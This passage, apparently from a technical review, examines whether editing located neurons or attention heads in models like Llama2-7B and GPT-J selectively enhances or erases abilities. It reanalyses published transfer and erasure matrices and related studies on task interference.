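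This would also explain why the Emotion edit helped with GSM8K. Both datasets require the model to choose from a set of answers, and Emotion training could teach this as well as mathematics training could. Code25K, which involves generating and completing code, would not teach it, and the Code25K edit gave no gain on either mathematics dataset. If this explanation is right, the GSM8K edit's 18.6-point advantage over random neurons on MetaMath may show only that tuning the located neurons taught the model to give valid answers sooner.

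The formula matters for negative transfer because a rise in v can hide a fall in c. The GSM8K edit's effect on IMDB may be an example. The unedited IMDB score must have been at least about 37%, since one erasure lowered it by 37 points. It was probably close to that, because two edits with the older method produced the same loss, as they would if each reduced the score to zero. On that estimate, the GSM8K edit raised the IMDB score from about 37% to 47%. If the test asks only whether a review is favourable, guessing would score 50%, so the edited model still did no better than guessing.

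Two different changes could produce this rise:

| | Valid answers (v) | Correct among valid (c) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, first case | 74% | 50% | 37% |
| Edited model, first case | 94% | 50% | 47% |
| Unedited model, second case | 60% | 62% | 37% |
| Edited model, second case | 95% | 49% | 47% |

These values of v and c are invented. In the first case, the edit only increases the number of usable answers. In the second, it also makes those answers less accurate, but the score still rises by 10 points. Readers cannot use the published matrix to distinguish between the two cases.

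The Emotion edit's effect on IMDB is the best evidence in the matrix that an edit helped with a related dataset. The edit raised the model's score by 35 points, from at least about 37% to roughly 72%, which is well above chance. Training random neurons on the same data would have raised it to only about 46%. Unless the test has an unusual balance of labels, the edit probably improved the model's judgement of reviews as well as its answer format.

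The fall on Emotion after the GSM8K edit is harder to interpret. The number of emotion labels is unknown. If there are six, random guessing would score 16.7%, so the unedited model, at 17.63%, would already have been close to chance. The fall to 13.5% might then reflect a change in which labels the model outputs most often when it guesses. A model that always gives the same label scores that label's share of the test set, which can be above or below chance.

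The one clear exception to the plateau near 25% came when Huang and colleagues zeroed the located neurons in GPT-J-6B and trained all the others. The GSM8K score rose from 26.25% after five epochs to 32.00% after ten. The second score is more than six standard errors above 25%, under the same assumption about the number of questions. Training most of the model may have taught it some mathematics. It might also have learned to spot patterns in the wrong options, since larger models do better in the *Artifacts or Abduction* experiments that show only the answer choices.

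Multiple-choice tests can be useful for measuring mathematical ability. Zhang and colleagues found that models' scores on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K correlated strongly with their scores on the original. But a correlation across many models does not help much in interpreting a change from 0% to 25% in one model. Reporting v and c separately would help, as would repeating the test with open-ended questions.

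### A second model with a lower floor

The GPT-J-6B results look quite different at first. Each cell below gives the change for located neurons, then the change for random neurons. The first heat map has "Erase data" on its vertical axis, but it is captioned as enhancement and its values match the enhancement scores.

| Edited for | GSM8K | MetaMath | Emotion | IMDB | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
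| GSM8K | 27 / 26 | 26 / 24 | 13 / 14 | 51 / 12 | 11 / 11 |
| Emotion | 25 / 3.2 | 25 / 0.89 | 49 / 29 | 51 / 32 | 11 / 11 |
| Code25K | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 12 / 11 |

In GPT-J, no effect is negative, and the GSM8K edit raised the Emotion score by 13 points, whereas it lowered the score by 4.1 points in Llama2-7B. This difference seems to reflect the models' starting scores rather than a conflict between mathematics and emotion in Llama2-7B and mutual support in GPT-J. Subtracting the gains from the final scores implies that GPT-J began at about 0% on both GSM8K and Emotion, so its Emotion score after the GSM8K edit was about 13%. Llama2-7B began at 17.63% on Emotion and fell to about 13.5% after the same edit.

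The two edited models thus ended with almost the same score. The transfer effects have opposite signs because one model started above that score and the other below it. The random-neuron controls also scored about 14% in both models. A sensible guess is that training a few neurons on GSM8K makes either model answer the Emotion questions in some fixed way that scores 13% or 14%, but confirming this would require examining the answers.

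The GPT-J results cannot confirm the other negative effects in Llama2-7B either. GPT-J started at zero on Emotion, so the Code25K edit could not lower that score, and it probably started near zero on IMDB as well. The four zeros in the Code25K row show only that training on code did not help with these datasets. Only the Code25K score, which started at about 40%, had clear room to fall, and the edits for GSM8K and Emotion raised it by the same amount as editing random neurons did.

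The GSM8K edit's advantage on MetaMath was also smaller in GPT-J (2 points) than in Llama2-7B (18.6 points). This difference may be due more to the threshold than to the model. The GPT-J values match Huang and colleagues' scores for a threshold of 3, although another of their tables labels the experiment 6. Llama2-7B shows a similar difference between thresholds on GSM8K itself. After ten epochs, the edit's advantage over random neurons was 20.5 points at a threshold of 6 but only 2.6 at 3, because the larger random set also scored close to 25%.

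The IMDB results suggest the same thing. If GPT-J started near zero, the edits for GSM8K and Emotion both raised it to about 51%, almost exactly the accuracy expected from guessing between two labels. The 39-point advantage of the located GSM8K neurons over random ones would then come from giving valid answers more often. The good evidence for transfer from Emotion to IMDB in Llama2-7B does not extend to GPT-J, where a mathematics edit did just as well.

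### Erasure in two models

Huang and colleagues also zeroed the neurons located for each dataset and tested the model on all five. Their matrices for the two Llama models use the default threshold:

| Model | Erased for | GSM8K | MetaMath | Emotion | IMDB | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | GSM8K | 0 | 0 | −16 | −37 | −4.2 |
| Llama2-7B | Emotion | 0 | 0.05 | −14 | −36 | −5.8 |
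| Llama2-7B | Code25K | 0 | 0.15 | −16 | −2.6 | −8 |
| Llama2-13B | GSM8K | −0.37 | 0.35 | −16 | 36 | −4.3 |
| Llama2-13B | Emotion | 0.12 | 0.75 | −27 | 1.9 | −6.7 |
| Llama2-13B | Code25K | −0.37 | −0.35 | −32 | −12 | −28 |

In Llama2-7B, erasing the neurons located for GSM8K lowered the Emotion score by 16 points, while erasing Emotion's own neurons lowered it by 14. The unedited score was only 17.63%, so both erasures removed most of what the model could lose, leaving it with about 2% and 3% of the questions correct, respectively. This difference does not show that the GSM8K neurons matter more for Emotion.

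Llama2-13B scored 31.96% on Emotion before editing, so its results show the differences between the edits more clearly. Erasing the GSM8K neurons removed about half of that score, and erasing Emotion's own neurons removed most of it. Erasing the Code25K neurons, which an editor might do to remove programming ability, lowered the Emotion score to about zero.

Erasure involves no training data, so the random-neuron erasures described earlier can serve as a control for any row. They barely changed the Emotion and Code25K scores, so the losses here depend on which neurons are erased. By contrast, enhancing random neurons harmed Emotion nearly as much as enhancing the localized ones. Huang and colleagues give no random-erasure results for IMDB or MetaMath.

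Code25K provides the clearest sign that some located neurons matter more for their own dataset. Both unedited models scored above 40% on it, so their scores had room to fall. In both models, erasing the GSM8K neurons lowered the Code25K score least, and erasing the Code25K neurons lowered it most. The difference is much larger in the 13B model, which lost 4.3 and 28 points, than in the 7B model, which lost 4.2 and 8. The Code25K results fit the statement by Huang and colleagues that their edits have little impact on other types of dataset, but the Emotion results do not.

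On IMDB, erasing the GSM8K neurons lowered the 7B model's score by 37 points but raised the 13B model's by 36. Huang and colleagues do not comment on the reversal. The improvement may be real, since an erased component can have been interfering with a task, as Nguyen and colleagues found with attention heads. But it could also reflect a low starting score. Erasing the Code25K neurons lowered the 13B model's IMDB score by 12 points, so the unedited score was at least about 12%, and a gain of 36 points would bring it to at least about 47%. The model could therefore have gone from giving many unusable answers to guessing between two labels. The improvement would be harder to dismiss if the unedited score was much higher than 12%, but the published figures do not settle whether it was.

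Even within the 7B model, the same erasure can affect datasets with apparently similar subjects very differently. Emotion and IMDB both require judging feeling in text, but erasing the Code25K neurons nearly eliminated the score on Emotion while lowering the IMDB score by only 2.6 points. Perhaps the erasure disrupted something specific to the Emotion test, such as choosing among several labels, and left the model's ability to judge sentiment largely intact.

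### Erasure followed by training

The "without located" condition erases the located neurons and trains all the others. Its matrix contains some of the largest negative numbers among Huang and colleagues' enhancement results, including −29 for GSM8K on IMDB. Because of the erasure, these numbers don't isolate the harm from training most of the model, though they are easy to misread that way.

Comparing them with the erasure matrix shows where the harm came from. Each cell gives Llama2-7B's change from its unedited score after erasure, followed by the change after erasure and training:

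| Dataset | GSM8K | MetaMath | Emotion | IMDB | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 → 25 | 0 → 24 | −16 → −4.5 | −37 → −29 | −4.2 → 5.2 |
| Emotion | 0 → 1.4 | 0.05 → 0.4 | −14 → 32 | −36 → −26 | −5.8 → 4.5 |
| Code25K | 0 → 0 | 0.15 → 0.25 | −16 → −13 | −2.6 → −3.5 | −8 → 5.7 |

Training on GSM8K recovered about 8 of the 37 points by which erasure had lowered the IMDB score, and training on Emotion recovered about 10 of 36. The score fell further during training in only one cell, Code25K on IMDB, by 0.9 points. Nearly all of the negative transfer in this condition therefore comes from the erasure.

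The Code25K column supports the earlier suspicion that almost any training raises this score. After the erasures, training the remaining neurons on mathematics added 9.4 points, on emotions 10.3 and on code 13.7, so most of the gain again required no programming data.

The rest of Llama2-7B learned the Emotion task well without the located neurons, but its GSM8K score rose by only 1.4 points, compared with 24 after training the located neurons. In this model, learning to give valid answers on one multiple-choice dataset may have transferred to another through the located neurons. The GPT-J results don't support this explanation, because training its other neurons on Emotion with the located ones set to zero still raised GSM8K by 24 points and IMDB by 53.

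## Deciding what the results say about capability control

Capability control is the claim that an edit changes one ability wherever the model uses it and leaves other abilities alone. For edits to located neurons, it combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- Repeatability: the method finds nearly the same neurons when it gets different examples of the same kind.
- Generality: editing those neurons changes the score on every dataset that needs the ability.
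- Selectivity: editing them leaves the scores on other datasets alone.

The split-half tests described earlier support repeatability. The transfer matrices bear on generality and selectivity, but how to read them depends on whether the tested dataset is related to the edited one. For enhancement, the possible results mean the following:

| Transfer effect | On a related dataset | On an unrelated dataset |
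|---|---|---|
| Gain | Supports generality | Counts against selectivity |
| Zero | Counts against generality | Supports selectivity |
| Loss | Counts against generality | Counts against selectivity |

For edits meant to erase a capability, gain and loss are swapped in the middle column. Whether an edit is meant to strengthen or erase a capability, a change of zero is informative only if the score could have risen or fallen.

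An unchanged score can count for or against the claim, depending on whether the dataset is related to the tuned task, so whoever edits the model has to declare which datasets are related before seeing any results. Otherwise they could easily call a dataset related when its score rises and unrelated when its score doesn't change, and then only a drop could count against the edit.

The declaration also has to name the ability. According to Huang and colleagues, the mathematics datasets require mathematical competence, multiple-choice skill and language comprehension. Emotion and IMDB require sentiment analysis and the same two general skills, and Code25K requires programming and comprehension. If shared comprehension makes datasets related, all five are related and none can be used to test selectivity. If only mathematics counts, the GSM8K edit should improve performance on MetaMath and leave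 performance on the other three unchanged.

### The case for the located neurons

Huang and colleagues have a reasonable case. Their GSM8K edit raised the MetaMath score by 22 points, while training random neurons on the same data raised it by 3.4. On datasets not used in training, enhancing the located neurons in Llama2-7B raised scores by an average of 11.18 points, against 3.20 for random neurons. The advantage remains at the lower threshold of 3 (9.43 against 5.20) and in GPT-J-6B (17.66 against 9.00).

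They also read each set of located neurons as a "collection of capabilities" rather than a single ability, so a set includes multiple-choice skill and comprehension as well as mathematics or sentiment. This would explain why GSM8K and Emotion share 40% of their located neurons, while neither shares more than 15% with Code25K, and why training on emotions helped with mathematics questions.

A separate experiment prompted the search for abilities. It used 1,000 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt asked for the answer to a sum and the other asked for Python code to compute it. Parameters that responded to both prompts in a pair came to 15.6%, those that responded to every answer prompt to 7.3%, and those that responded to every coding prompt to 8.6%. The experiment does not tie these parameters to an ability, although it is striking that so many recur across 1,000 prompts. It also does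 not show how many parameters respond to every prompt of both kinds. If most of the recurring parameters do, they may just help the model read short prompts with numbers in them.

MetaMath is also a fairly weak test of generality. It shares 92% of its located neurons with GSM8K, almost as much as two halves of GSM8K share with each other (96%), so the method barely distinguishes the two datasets. The gain on MetaMath also doesn't depend on the located neurons. When Huang and colleagues zeroed them and trained the rest of the model on GSM8K, the MetaMath score still rose by 24 points.

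### What the average hides

The figure of 11.18 covers twelve transfer effects, four for each edit. Averaging the published matrices row by row, with each edit's own dataset left out, gives these means:

| Edited for | Located neurons | Random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Emotion | 24.0 | 5.3 | 18.7 |
| Code25K | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The three means for located neurons average 11.0, which agrees with 11.18 given the rounding in the heat map. About four fifths of the total advantage over random neurons comes from the Emotion edit. The Code25K edit has no such advantage, and in GPT-J its row averages zero. A reader who saw only the overall average would expect a programming edit to raise scores on other datasets by about 11 points.

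A more basic problem with using this average as evidence of control is that it combines gains on related and unrelated datasets. Suppose an edit for GSM8K raised MetaMath by 22 points and changed nothing else. If mathematics is the intended ability, that result would be ideal, yet its average would be only 5.5, about half that of the actual edit. A high average shows that training these neurons had broad benefits, which may be welcome but doesn't show that the edit was selective.

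How to interpret the Emotion edit's results depends on which ability the edit was declared to target. If the intended ability is judging sentiment, the 35-point gain on IMDB supports generality, while the gains of 24 and 25 points on the mathematics datasets count against selectivity. If the intended ability is answering multiple-choice questions, all these gains support generality, but the GSM8K edit, which trains the same skill, should then have improved performance on Emotion.

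The GSM8K edit does best under the narrow declaration. Compared with editing random neurons, it raised the MetaMath score by 18.6 points and changed scores on the three other datasets by between −0.3 and 2.7 points. I would consider this row the strongest evidence for control in the matrix if it were clear that the models learned mathematics rather than just how to give a valid answer.

### Testing the bundle explanation

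Tuning the neurons located for GSM8K slightly lowered the score on Emotion. If those neurons hold multiple-choice skill and comprehension as well as mathematics, tuning them should have raised the score, because Emotion needs both general skills.

Tuning random neurons lowered the Emotion score almost as much as tuning the located ones, so the fall is weak evidence that the located neurons harm Emotion. The lack of a gain still counts against generality, whatever caused the small loss, because tuning the located neurons neither raised the score nor did better than tuning random ones. Sampling error might hide a gain of a point or two, but probably not one close to the 18.6 points gained on MetaMath. The GPT-J results do not support generality either, since tuning random neurons raised its Emotion score as much as the GSM8K edit did.

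Huang and colleagues could reply that a lack of the shared skills did not limit Llama2-7B on Emotion. The unedited model scored 17.63% there and 0% on GSM8K, so it may already have been able to handle the Emotion question format and lacked only the ability to recognize emotions. Training on mathematics would then not have helped, which would explain why the transfer ran only from Emotion to GSM8K. One could test this by keeping the format of each dataset but making the content trivial, for instance by asking the model to pick the option that names a colour. If this explanation is right, the unedited model should do well in the Emotion format and badly in the GSM8K format.

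Another possible reply is that the neurons do hold several abilities, but training on mathematics improves only some of them. That may well be true, but then the explanation no longer predicts that tuning the neurons will improve performance on other datasets that use those abilities. A gain on another dataset would support the explanation, but a missing gain would not count against it. To be useful for editing capabilities, the explanation would have to specify in advance which skills a given training set will improve.

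The erasure results are ambiguous. Zeroing the GSM8K neurons removed most of Llama2-7B's Emotion score, as one would expect if the two tasks depend on shared skills. But zeroing the Code25K neurons removed just as much, although only 13% of the located neurons for Code25K and Emotion coincide. Either a few shared neurons matter a great deal or the erasures cause more general damage, and the overlap percentage is not enough to determine which.

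### Whether a successful edit shows where an ability is

Doubts about inferring a location from an edit predate this work. In 2023, Hase and colleagues examined 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. They used causal tracing to locate each fact. They added noise to the words naming the subject so that the model no longer gave the correct answer, then restored the internal states of a few layers and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Next, they used ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing one weight matrix, to replace each fact with a false one.

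Tracing a fact to particular layers gave no useful guidance on where to edit it with ROME. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Much of that 94.7% may reflect poor results at the last layer, since ROME's average success exceeded 96% at every other tested layer. When Hase and colleagues redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, the tracing effect was related to success, but choosing one good layer for all facts still worked better than using tracing to choose layers.

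That experiment concerned layers and single facts, but *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* raises a problem that applies more directly to the random-neuron control. Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They chose the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and compared them with 16 random sets of the same size. With a simple edit that adds a fixed vector to each head's output, the chosen heads did far better than the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set. With these edits, the random heads were often as good as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of tuning all the heads. They also tested 24 single heads drawn at random, and five of these were each enough alone to get a similar result.

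The advantage of the chosen heads therefore depended on a weak editing method. Huang and colleagues used the same optimizer and learning rate for located and random neurons. This is fair in one sense, but random neurons may need a higher rate or more training to reach the same score. The random neurons' slow start on GSM8K at the lower threshold, described earlier, may be an example. Anyone who wants to argue that the located neurons are special should tune the training settings separately for each set.

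### Stable selections and unique ones

A method can also find neurons that predict a behaviour well even though many other neurons would predict it equally well. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, examined this for hallucination, models' tendency to state false or unsupported things. They asked two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical version MedGemma, 2,000 questions from each of three datasets and collected ten answers per question. They kept the questions where all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups using the contributions of 348,160 neurons, with a penalty that sets most of the classifier's coefficients to zero. The neurons with nonzero coefficients were the "hallucination neurons".

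In Gemma, between four and ten neurons remained for each dataset, and they predicted hallucination well on two of the three. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the classifier ranked a hallucinated answer above a correct one 97% of the time. But the particular neurons were not unique:

- Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with some neuron that the classifier had not selected.
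- When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, the average IoU between selections was only 0.45 to 0.69.
- Under a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most 25% of the selected neurons stayed near the top of the ranking.

The penalty tends to keep one neuron, chosen more or less arbitrarily, from a group of correlated neurons and drop the rest. Two selections can therefore share no neurons and still carry similar information. The selections for BioASQ and NQ-Open, a set of web questions, had no neurons in common, yet a classifier trained on NQ-Open ranked BioASQ answers correctly 81% of the time.

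The selected neurons had little effect on behaviour. Silencing nine of them in Gemma lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only one percentage point of the drop was specific to the selection. That point could be noise, because the significance test compared the silenced model only with the intact one. Cavus and colleagues did not check whether other abilities survived, so their results do not show whether the effect was selective. They name this check as the most important follow-up.

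The neurons in Huang and colleagues' experiments were more stable, with an IoU between halves of a dataset of 0.72 to 0.97 across three models, above the 0.7 that Cavus and colleagues suggest as a minimum. Huang and colleagues' method scores each neuron separately, so it doesn't drop a neuron because a similar one is already in the set. But even when the selection is stable, neurons outside it can still act as substitutes. A harder control than random neurons would be to tune neurons that are outside the set but strongly correlated with the located ones, which Cavus and colleagues propose for their own experiments. Good substitutes would do no harm when the goal is to enhance an ability, but after erasure they might let the model recover the ability with a little training.

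### Erasing heads

The best evidence that a small edit can be both general and selective comes from Bair and colleagues, who erased five attention heads at a time in six models. Erasing heads chosen on GSM8K lowered the score on that benchmark by 22.8 points (Llama-3.2-1B) to 60.5 points (Qwen-2.5-7B). The average of four general benchmarks fell by no more than 1.3 points in any model.

The losses also extended to second datasets for the same ability. When Bair and colleagues erased GSM8K heads, as described earlier, arithmetic fell by 60.2 points while the general benchmarks fell by 1.0. All of these tests are multiple-choice, so damage to multiple-choice skill cannot explain the fall in arithmetic. Bair and colleagues also tested a second programming dataset, which Huang and colleagues did not. Erasing heads chosen on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on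 MBPP by 11.7 points and its score on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, by 15.9.

Repeatability is weaker. With 100 evaluations, the method found on average a third of the five heads that a search through every head ranked highest, and with 300 evaluations about half. Missing some of these heads matters less because two of them account for a 35-point loss on GSM8K and the other three contribute little. For swearing, though, the size of the loss was unstable. In Qwen-2.5-14B it averaged 32.6 points, with a standard deviation of 30.2 over three runs, so an editor could not rely on any single run.

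The effects were also selective partly because Bair and colleagues excluded universal heads. This is sensible, and an editor tuning neurons could do the same. But the experiments measured what a model loses when heads are silenced, so they don't show whether training the same heads would improve mathematics everywhere without disturbing anything else.

### Training part of the network

*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026), which studies training rather than erasure, suggests that generality and selectivity can conflict. Ramnauth and Scassellati taught Llama-3.1-8B five kinds of new material, applying LoRA either to every layer or only to an early, middle or late quarter of the layers. For each kind they wrote 25 items, such as an invented word with a meaning or a rule about when to respond in a certain way. They measured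 transfer, the model's accuracy when it has to use an item in a new context, and boundedness, how often the model correctly avoids using an item on similar prompts where that item does not apply.

The table shows the score after training part of the network minus the score after training all of it, in percentage points:

| Material | Layers trained | Transfer | Boundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | Early | −44.3 | +28.3 |
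| New facts | Late | −18.9 | +23.8 |
| Rules of behaviour | Middle | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| Cause and effect | Middle | −12.2 | 0 |

In every row, training part of the network produced less transfer than training all of it, but clearly improved boundedness only for words and facts. For the fifth kind of material, multi-step procedures, the middle layers transferred 6.2 points less than the full network, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Full training also adjusts four times as many parameters, but Ramnauth and Scassellati found largely the same patterns when they trained equal numbers of parameters.

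New facts also transferred 42.7 points better after training in late layers than in early ones, and late layers had the advantage in all five model families tested. A localized edit that doesn't transfer may therefore be in the wrong place or too narrow, so the lack of transfer doesn't by itself show that the two datasets have no ability in common.

The experiments used blocks of eight layers rather than located neurons, and the material was artificial. Boundedness is also narrower than selectivity because it covers only misuse of the newly learned item. Ramnauth and Scassellati leave tests on unrelated benchmarks to future work, so a model could score well on boundedness and still have become worse at recognizing emotions or writing code.

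## Finding why tuning one task harms another

A negative entry in a transfer matrix shows the size of the harm but not its cause. Two tasks may require opposite behavior from the same component. An edit in an early layer may disturb every later layer. Tuning one task may also change neurons that another task uses, even if tuning the other task would change mostly different neurons. The model's size and design also matter, as does the choice of weights to train. An editor needs to know the cause because the remedies differ. For example, moving an edit to a later layer might stop it from disturbing other computations, but it would not help two tasks that require opposite behavior from the same component.

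### Opposite demands on one component

The small attention model of Nguyen and colleagues, introduced earlier, has a single coefficient w for the feature U, which task A needs at 0 and task B at a. Once the model has learned everything else, its squared errors are

error on A = w², error on B = (w − a)².

Joint training converges to w = a/2. The table shows the errors when a = 2. The errors in the middle row come from applying Nguyen and colleagues' formulas to a tuning edit that moves the coefficient halfway to zero.

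| Coefficient w | Error on task A | Error on task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (joint training) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (tuned for task A) | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 0 (head removed) | 0 | 4 |

The tuning edit removes three quarters of task A's error and more than doubles task B's. In general, lowering w from 1 by an amount d changes task A's error by −2d + d² and task B's by 2d + d². A very small edit therefore raises task B's error by about as much as it lowers task A's, and the difference, 2d², grows with the square of the edit's size.

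The two tasks conflict only when w is between 0 and 2. A poorly trained model with w = 3 would have an error of 9 on task A and 1 on task B. Lowering w to 2.5 would reduce these errors to 6.25 and 0.25, so training for task A would help task B too. So the same pair of tasks can show positive transfer in one model and negative transfer in another.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under restrictive assumptions, training can place the disputed coefficient in a single head. Their model has one attention layer with three heads. The feature directions are fixed, and the weight matrices are diagonal, so features cannot mix. Training starts from very small random weights and uses gradient descent on the exact average loss, in sufficiently small steps. Each of the three features then ends up in one head, independently and with equal probability for each head. The head carrying U carries neither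 of the other two features with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and in that case removing that head has the effect in the bottom row.

Task A gains in more cases than that. By the same error formulas, removing the head helps task A whenever the head does not also carry V, the feature task A needs, which happens with probability 2/3. If the head carries task B's own feature W as well as U, task B loses more.

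The theorem concerns removal, but the model also suggests where tuning would do harm. Heads that don't carry U have tiny weights for it, and gradient descent hardly changes those weights. Training one of these heads for task A would barely help task A or harm task B. Tuning the head that carries U would help task A the most, but it would also do the most damage to task B.

A real transformer might avoid the conflict, since a larger network with non-linear layers might learn to switch U on and off depending on the task. This model can't do that because it is linear in its features, even though the two tasks' inputs can be told apart because V appears only in task A and W only in task B.

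In their experiments on real language models, Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether a gain on one task lowered performance on another. For each of 12 pairs of a model and a task, they removed each head in turn, selected the ten whose removal helped most, and tried removing every combination of up to three of these. The largest gain was SmolLM3's 13 points in arithmetic, described earlier, followed by Llama-3.2-3B's rise from 68.00% to 74.30%, also in arithmetic. Some of the other gains are small enough to be doubtful, such as SmolLM3's 1.6 points on MBPP, which amount to 8 of 500 programming problems.

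Nguyen and colleagues report each edited model's score only on the task for which they chose the heads. Testing the same 12 edited models on the other three benchmarks would have given 36 transfer effects. Without these, it is unclear whether the edit that improved SmolLM3's arithmetic also lowered its score on another task.

An editor can check for this kind of conflict without further training by slightly strengthening and then slightly weakening the suspected component's output, testing both tasks each time. If the tasks need opposite changes, one score should rise as the other falls. If the second task merely depends on the component, its score should be highest near the original strength and fall in both directions.

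### Similar tasks and overwritten features

Tuning can also destroy a feature that another task needs, which is worse than giving the feature the wrong weight. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) contains a theorem about this for a simplified network in which each task has its own group of neurons aligned with a feature direction. In this network, fine-tuning on a new task can turn an old task's neurons towards the new direction at least as fast as it turns the new task's own neurons. By the time the network has learned the new task, the old task's neurons no longer represent the old feature.

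This happens when the two directions are more similar than random ones would be. If the features lie in an s-dimensional space, their inner product must exceed a threshold on the order of 1/√s, or about 0.1 for s = 100. The theorem also requires the other task's neurons to be sufficiently aligned with the new direction at the start. Under these conditions, related tasks are at greater risk than unrelated ones.

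*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) presents a theoretical analysis in which tasks interfere most when they share features but need them in different directions. Nearly identical tasks interfere less, and tasks that use separate features interfere least, so greater similarity does not always mean greater harm. This could explain why training on positive and negative sentiment can interfere with a finer set of emotion labels. The analysis also predicts more damage in deeper networks when the shared features are misaligned.

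A localized edit should give other tasks some protection, because it freezes all neurons outside the located set. Another task's neurons can be overwritten only if they are also in that set. To check whether the edit overwrote them, one can train a simple classifier to detect that task's feature from their activations before and after the edit. If the feature is still detectable afterward, adjusting the strength of the neurons may restore the task's score. Otherwise, only undoing the edit or retraining will help.

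### Changes in an early layer

Layers run in sequence, so an edit to an early layer changes the input to all later ones. In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) report that amplifying one task's neurons harmed another task, but not the reverse, and they attribute this to the order of the layers. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model with 24 layers. For each task, they found the neurons that were more active on its prompts than on neutral text and multiplied those neurons' output by a fixed factor, without changing any weights.

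Amplifying 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by a factor of 2.5 lowered poetry fluency by 8 to 12 percentage points, but amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 did not meaningfully change arithmetic performance. Akhtar and colleagues explain that the arithmetic edit alters everything computed from layer 8 onwards, including the poetry computation in layer 21. The poetry edit takes effect after the arithmetic computation in layer 8 is complete.

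The first half of this explanation describes the architecture correctly, but the experiment is weak evidence for the asymmetry. Before any edit, GPT-2 gave the correct arithmetic answer a probability of only 0.3% to 2.6%, so that probability could not have fallen by 8 points, and the missing harm to arithmetic may be a floor effect. Akhtar and colleagues also do not define poetry fluency or report a result for 15 random neurons in layer 8. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the layer-8 intervention has almost no effect on poetry or coding, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 8 to 12 points.

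Arithmetic results still have to pass through the last layers before the model produces an answer, so an edit as late as layer 21 can change that answer directly. The edit might have left arithmetic unharmed because the poetry neurons are hardly active on arithmetic prompts, rather than because it came late.

An editor could test for propagation by recording the activations of the later layers in the unedited model and inserting them into the edited model while it answers the second task's questions. If this restores the score, the harm passes through those layers. If it doesn't, the edited neurons probably affect the answer through their direct contribution to the final hidden state. A simpler check is to compare the harm from edits of equal size in early and late layers, but this is useful only if the late edit still improves its own task.

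### Changed neurons that another task uses

Two tasks can also interfere when training for each changes mostly different neurons. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, studied this in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it the correct ones. They trained the model on programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order, and tested it on all four after each stage:

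| Test | Original model | After programming | After mathematics | After question answering | After writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.19 | 59.63 | 66.49 | 59.90 | 57.66 |
| Programming | 29.57 | 52.67 | 50.69 | 50.99 | 50.47 |
| Question answering | 60.64 | 60.89 | 60.52 | 62.34 | 62.34 |
| Creative writing | 82.44 | 82.40 | 81.44 | 81.79 | 86.52 |

Training on question answering lowered the mathematics score by 6.59 points and hardly changed the programming score. But when Ding and colleagues trained the original model on question answering alone, its mathematics score rose from 43.19 to 55.31. The sign of the transfer depended on the starting point, much as it does for the coefficient in the small attention model. The original model may also have improved because it still had something general to learn from either kind of training, such as how to present a final answer.

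Ding and colleagues arrived at their explanation for the fall in mathematics by eliminating two others.

The researchers first looked for opposing gradients. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are perpendicular. For mathematics and question answering, the cosine over the whole model stayed close to zero throughout joint training. The gradients consistently conflicted in some individual modules and consistently agreed in others, which the whole-model cosine does not show.

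Ding and colleagues next asked whether training on different subjects changed the same neurons. Training on a single subject left 77% to 89% of parameters practically unchanged. For each subject, they selected the 10% of neurons in each layer that changed most. The average overlap between two subjects' sets of neurons, measured as intersection over union (IoU), was below 0.19 for every pair.

The sets of most active neurons overlapped much more. For the top 10% by activation, the IoU was 0.515 for mathematics and question answering, the highest of any pair. Creative writing had an IoU of 0.263 to 0.296 with the other subjects. Ding and colleagues conclude that training on question answering changes neurons that mathematics also relies on, even when mathematics training had mostly left them unchanged.

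This does not fully rule out shared neurons as a cause. An IoU near 0.19 would be well above the value of about 0.05 expected from two random 10% samples, and would mean that the two sets share almost a third of their neurons. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this small intersection might still matter.

Shared active neurons also can't fully explain why tuning one task harms another, because they are common. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most neurons active for one task are also active for others, and some are active for 15 tasks. Programming and mathematics share active neurons too, yet training on programming greatly improved performance on mathematics.

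Whether training on one task helps or harms another may depend on whether both move the weights in similar directions. In the neurons that changed most for both subjects, training on programming and mathematics moved the weights in broadly similar directions at every depth. Training on mathematics and question answering moved them in opposite directions in layers 3 to 6 and in similar directions in layers 14 to 21. Some of the harm may therefore come from tasks needing opposite changes to the same neurons, as in the small attention model.

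#### Undoing part of the change

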